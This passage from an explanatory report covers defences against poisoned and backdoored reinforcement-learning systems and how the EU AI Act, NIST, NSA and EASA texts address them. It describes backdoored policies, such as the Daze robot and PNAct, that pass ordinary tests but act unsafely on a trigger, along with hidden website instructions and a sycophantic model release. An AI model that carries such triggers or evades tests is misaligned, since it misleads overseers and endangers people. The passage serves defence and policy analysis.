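For a wheeled robot, the limit can come from its braking distance. A robot that brakes at a metres per second squared needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v. If the nearest obstacle is d metres ahead, the program therefore caps the speed at √(2ad). With a = 0.5, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second when it has 1 metre of clear space, but only 0.5 when it has 25 centimetres. In the Daze crossing test, the backdoored robot's target action was full speed ahead. A limiter would have slowed it as the other robot came close. (The formula assumes that the obstacle is still and the brakes act at once, so a real limit needs a margin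 for both.)

A policy trained to respect safety limits still needs a limiter. In safe RL, a policy maximises its return while keeping a separate measure of harm below a set level. *PNAct* (2025) describes a backdoored policy of this kind, which takes the best safe action in normal states and the best unsafe action when the trigger is present, so it would appear to obey its limits in ordinary tests. The limiter should therefore be a separate program with fixed rules, from a different supplier, and preferably with its own distance sensor.

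Some harmful behaviour consists entirely of permitted commands. A warehouse robot can take parcels to the wrong shelf while staying within its speed limit, and motor commands within the normal range made the simulated hopping robot fall over. An attacker who knows the limits can also choose a target action that stays within them.

Stopping can also be unsafe, since a walking robot that freezes may fall and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash. The limiter needs a fallback suited to the machine, such as pulling over slowly or handing control to a person.

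Tighter limits restrict what an attacker can do, but they also slow every ordinary journey. If the wheeled robot's operator assumes its brakes are half as strong, the permitted speed at any given distance falls by about 30%.

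## What laws, standards and agencies require of systems that keep learning

Operators can mostly choose whether to add a speed limiter or search a policy for triggers. The European Union has passed a law that will require some companies to protect their systems against poisoning, but those duties do not apply yet. Guidance from American and allied agencies is voluntary, and Europe's aviation regulator has not yet extended its proposed AI rules to RL. Most of these texts also focus on datasets, whereas several of the attacks above came through a simulator, a practice opponent or a voting button.

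### Who the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, so in most of the cases above the provider is also the operator. A system can be high-risk because of its field of use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one.

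These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons.

General chatbots and coding assistants are not on the Act's high-risk list, so Tay, GPT-4o and Composer would probably have fallen outside the high-risk rules unless someone used them for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require cybersecurity for the most powerful ones but do not include the high-risk provision on feedback loops.

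The robot at the crossing is harder to classify. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for automation, convenience or efficiency does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. A supplier could claim that its navigation policy is meant solely for automation, but a regulator could reasonably answer that the policy has a safety function because it decides whether the robot waits for a clear junction or drives into traffic.

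The robot is also a machine, and the Omnibus moves most of the AI requirements for machines into the EU's separate machinery regulation. The European Commission has to write those requirements to reflect the ones in the AI Act, and they must apply by August 2028.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This test is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning, because retraining can change its behaviour completely while the network's structure, the reward and the training program stay the same. The preamble does not explain whether new weights count as a design change.

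### Feedback loops and attackers in Article 15

The main provision on tampering is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in full on the *Article 15* page of its AI Act help service. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs.

Software that assigns deliveries to individual workers by customer score might be high-risk, since employment is a listed field. Suppose it always picks the courier with the higher average. If courier A's first customer gives an unfair score of 0.2 and courier B averages 0.5, the software stops giving A orders and so never collects the scores that could correct A's average.

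UCB1, the algorithm in the earlier courier example, largely avoids this by giving neglected couriers another chance. But B's owner got more than 95% of the orders for B by tampering with the scores that UCB1 received. An operator could therefore handle the feedback loop properly and still be open to attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise discusses feedback loops as a natural cause of shifting data, separately from hostile inputs. This rule fits OpenAI's goblins more closely, because the model's own answers became training examples for its successor.

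A separate paragraph of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training dataset or of "pre-trained components used in training".

This wording clearly covers a poisoned task set or starting model. It probably also covers a malicious rollout buffer, which alters the records the policy learns from. It is less clear whether the wording covers Daze, the malicious-simulator attack, because the simulator produces misleading experience from the start and nobody edits a dataset. The general duty to resist tampering should still apply. A simulator that is itself a neural network might also count as a pre-trained component, and so might a downloaded practice opponent.

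Someone with an ordinary account has permission to vote, but not to plant false facts in other people's answers. Regulators have not had to decide whether a dishonest voter who does this is an unauthorised third party, because the duty does not apply yet.

### Changes agreed in advance

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system normally has to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider predetermined and documented at the first one. For example, the provider might specify which data an update may use and which tests the new version must pass.

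A poisoned update should fall outside the exemption, since no provider would list a backdoor among its planned changes. In practice, the provider would treat it as a permitted update if it passed the planned tests. A plan that requires only a minimum accuracy would let through most of the attacks described above, because they barely affected ordinary performance. A better plan would also limit how much any group of accounts can contribute, and require the provider to test for narrow changes and keep an earlier version ready. Article 43(4) leaves these choices to the provider and whoever assesses the system.

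In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act similarly lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

Monitoring after release could catch problems that advance planning misses. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, but the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by September 2027.

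### NIST's taxonomy

American guidance on poisoning relies heavily on NIST's voluntary taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST's project page lists RL among the learning methods covered, but the taxonomy itself defines RL in one sentence and has no section on it. The March 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

The taxonomy notes that data poisoning can affect every kind of learning, and that attackers may target human ratings because developers gather them from so many people. Its list of attacker capabilities includes control of third-party code, which covers a malicious rollout buffer. It has no entry for a simulator that returns false states or an opponent that loses on purpose.

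It is more useful on systems that learn in operation. Around the time of the Tay incident, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. Another example is software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain it because sensor readings drift as equipment ages. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor, so the software accepts those readings as normal during the real attack.

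Neither example involves RL, but in both the attacker poses as an ordinary source of new data, as a hostile Composer user would. Vassilev and colleagues also say that Tay's users updated it in real time, which Microsoft has not confirmed.

Their account of defences is candid about the weaknesses:

- **Cleaning the data** works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it. One method discards any example that lowers the model's accuracy, which would not remove a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.
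- **Reconstructing the trigger** usually assumes a fixed pattern, so a tone of voice or a coding style could defeat it.
- **Searching for backdoors in general** runs into a theoretical limit. Without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.
- **Comparing defences** is difficult because researchers test them under different assumptions and lack reliable common benchmarks.

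Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend, among other measures, treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the application to limit the damage the model can do. A separate speed limiter on a robot follows the same principle.

### Signing and tracking the data

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed practical advice. The US National Security Agency wrote it with two other American agencies and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and meant mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

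The agencies recommend recording where each piece of data came from and every change to it in a signed, append-only ledger. The original data should carry a digital signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the new version. The agencies explicitly include data used for RL from human feedback.

A ledger would help most with cleaning up after a case like OpenAI's goblins. If it records which model version wrote each example, an operator can find and remove everything a tampered version wrote.

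Signed records would do much less to keep false data out. A signed record of an upvote proves that nobody changed the vote afterwards, but not that the voter was honest. A simulator running Daze could likewise produce validly signed records of misleading experience. The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring certificates that datasets and models are free from "known compromised data". In the scenario from *Malice in Agentland*, a developer whose AI agent had picked up hidden instructions from a website could sign such a certificate in good faith.

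The guidance is stricter about updates. The NSA and its partners consider verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and they want that data held to the same security standards as the original training data. Cursor met part of this advice by testing every new version in its five-hour cycle, but testing a model does not show whether the user reactions it learned from were genuine.

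In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that no single defence can reliably prevent poisoning. He argues that agencies should assume some of it will succeed and plan how to work when they cannot fully trust a system. He also wants checks on the origin of data to begin when developers create a dataset or model, not when they deploy it.

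### Aviation has yet to include RL

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, which cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will add RL later. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

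A company with an RL flight controller cannot yet use this framework to show that the controller is trustworthy, though this is not a ban on RL. The framework is even further from covering controllers that learn in flight. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, builds on guidance that EASA issued in 2024 for models whose training ends before approval. Waller's presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a further edition and a wider technical scope among the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

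EASA has a practical reason to address RL later. In supervised learning, a manufacturer can hand over a fixed dataset, and an assessor can check whether it represents the conditions the aircraft will meet. An RL controller generates its data by acting in a simulator, so the assessor would have to examine the simulator as well.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, EU officials must take them "into account" when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. This leaves aviation authorities in charge of approval and enforcement.

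### Which parts of training would an operator have to examine?

The table applies the same question to all four texts.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Dataset | Simulator | User feedback | Outside agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Yes | Not named; the general duty probably applies | Yes for feedback loops; unclear for dishonest votes | Not named; a downloaded opponent may count as a pre-trained component |
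| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Recommended | Not a listed route of attack | Warns of poisoned ratings | Not a listed route of attack |
| NSA guidance | Voluntary | Recommended in detail | Not among its ten main practices | Recommended at every update | Not among its ten main practices |
| EASA proposal | Draft | For supervised and unsupervised learning | RL not yet covered | RL not yet covered | RL not yet covered |

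An operator could follow all the advice about datasets and still install a malicious simulator. For robots, the most likely place to close this gap is the AI requirements that the Commission has to write for machinery. These could require manufacturers to list everyone who can influence training, including the suppliers of simulators and practice opponents, and to explain how they checked each one.

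### What organisations do in practice

Surveys suggest that many organisations had little protection even for their datasets. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Poisoning was the attack that most worried the organisations. Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations used more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. However, a successful backdoor gives its victim no sign of exposure.

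In the World Economic Forum's more recent *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, only 37% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment. Cisco quotes this figure without a sample size. The question was not about poisoning, and an organisation that ran only an ordinary software scan could answer yes. Checks before deployment would also miss anything a system learned afterwards.

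None of these surveys measures how many organisations inspect their simulators or look for coordinated voting. Microsoft's November report on poisoned datasets and model checkpoints shows that at least one large supplier takes some of the problem seriously, but it does not show what Microsoft's customers do.

### Freezing a system or updating it

Under the strict position, found in EASA's existing guidance, training ends before approval. The system in use is then the approved version, which an operator can confirm by comparing hashes. The public cannot change a frozen system by voting, and the attacks on Gmail's filter would have had no effect if Google had never updated it.

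Frequent updates also give an attacker more attempts. Suppose an operator's tests catch 90% of poisoned updates, and an attacker tries to poison every one. With two releases a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With 33 updates in a week, as in a five-hour cycle, it is 1 − 0.9³³, or about 97%. (This assumes that each test is independent and that the operator does nothing after catching an attempt. A sensible operator would look for the source.)

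Cursor has made the strongest case for continuous updating, arguing that a model can learn things from real users that it cannot learn from a simulation. Another reason to update is that conditions change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images may differ from the ones its model was trained on. A spam filter that was never updated would have a worse problem, because spammers would keep adjusting their messages until they got through.

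EU lawmakers and the FDA allow changes to a system after approval if the provider has set the limits beforehand. An operator can apply the same idea by collecting data while the system is in use, training a separate copy and releasing it only after testing. This gives staff time to investigate suspicious feedback, but the system improves more slowly, and Cursor would have to train on older data, which suits its training method less well.

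That delay before release helps only if someone looks for the right problem and has the authority to stop the update. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

Freezing a system does not protect it against an attack that succeeded before approval. The Daze robots needed no further training to respond to the foam shape, and a matching hash would only have confirmed that the backdoored policy was unchanged. Their operator would have to release a new version to remove the backdoor, so a regulator that insists on frozen systems also needs a quick way to approve repairs.
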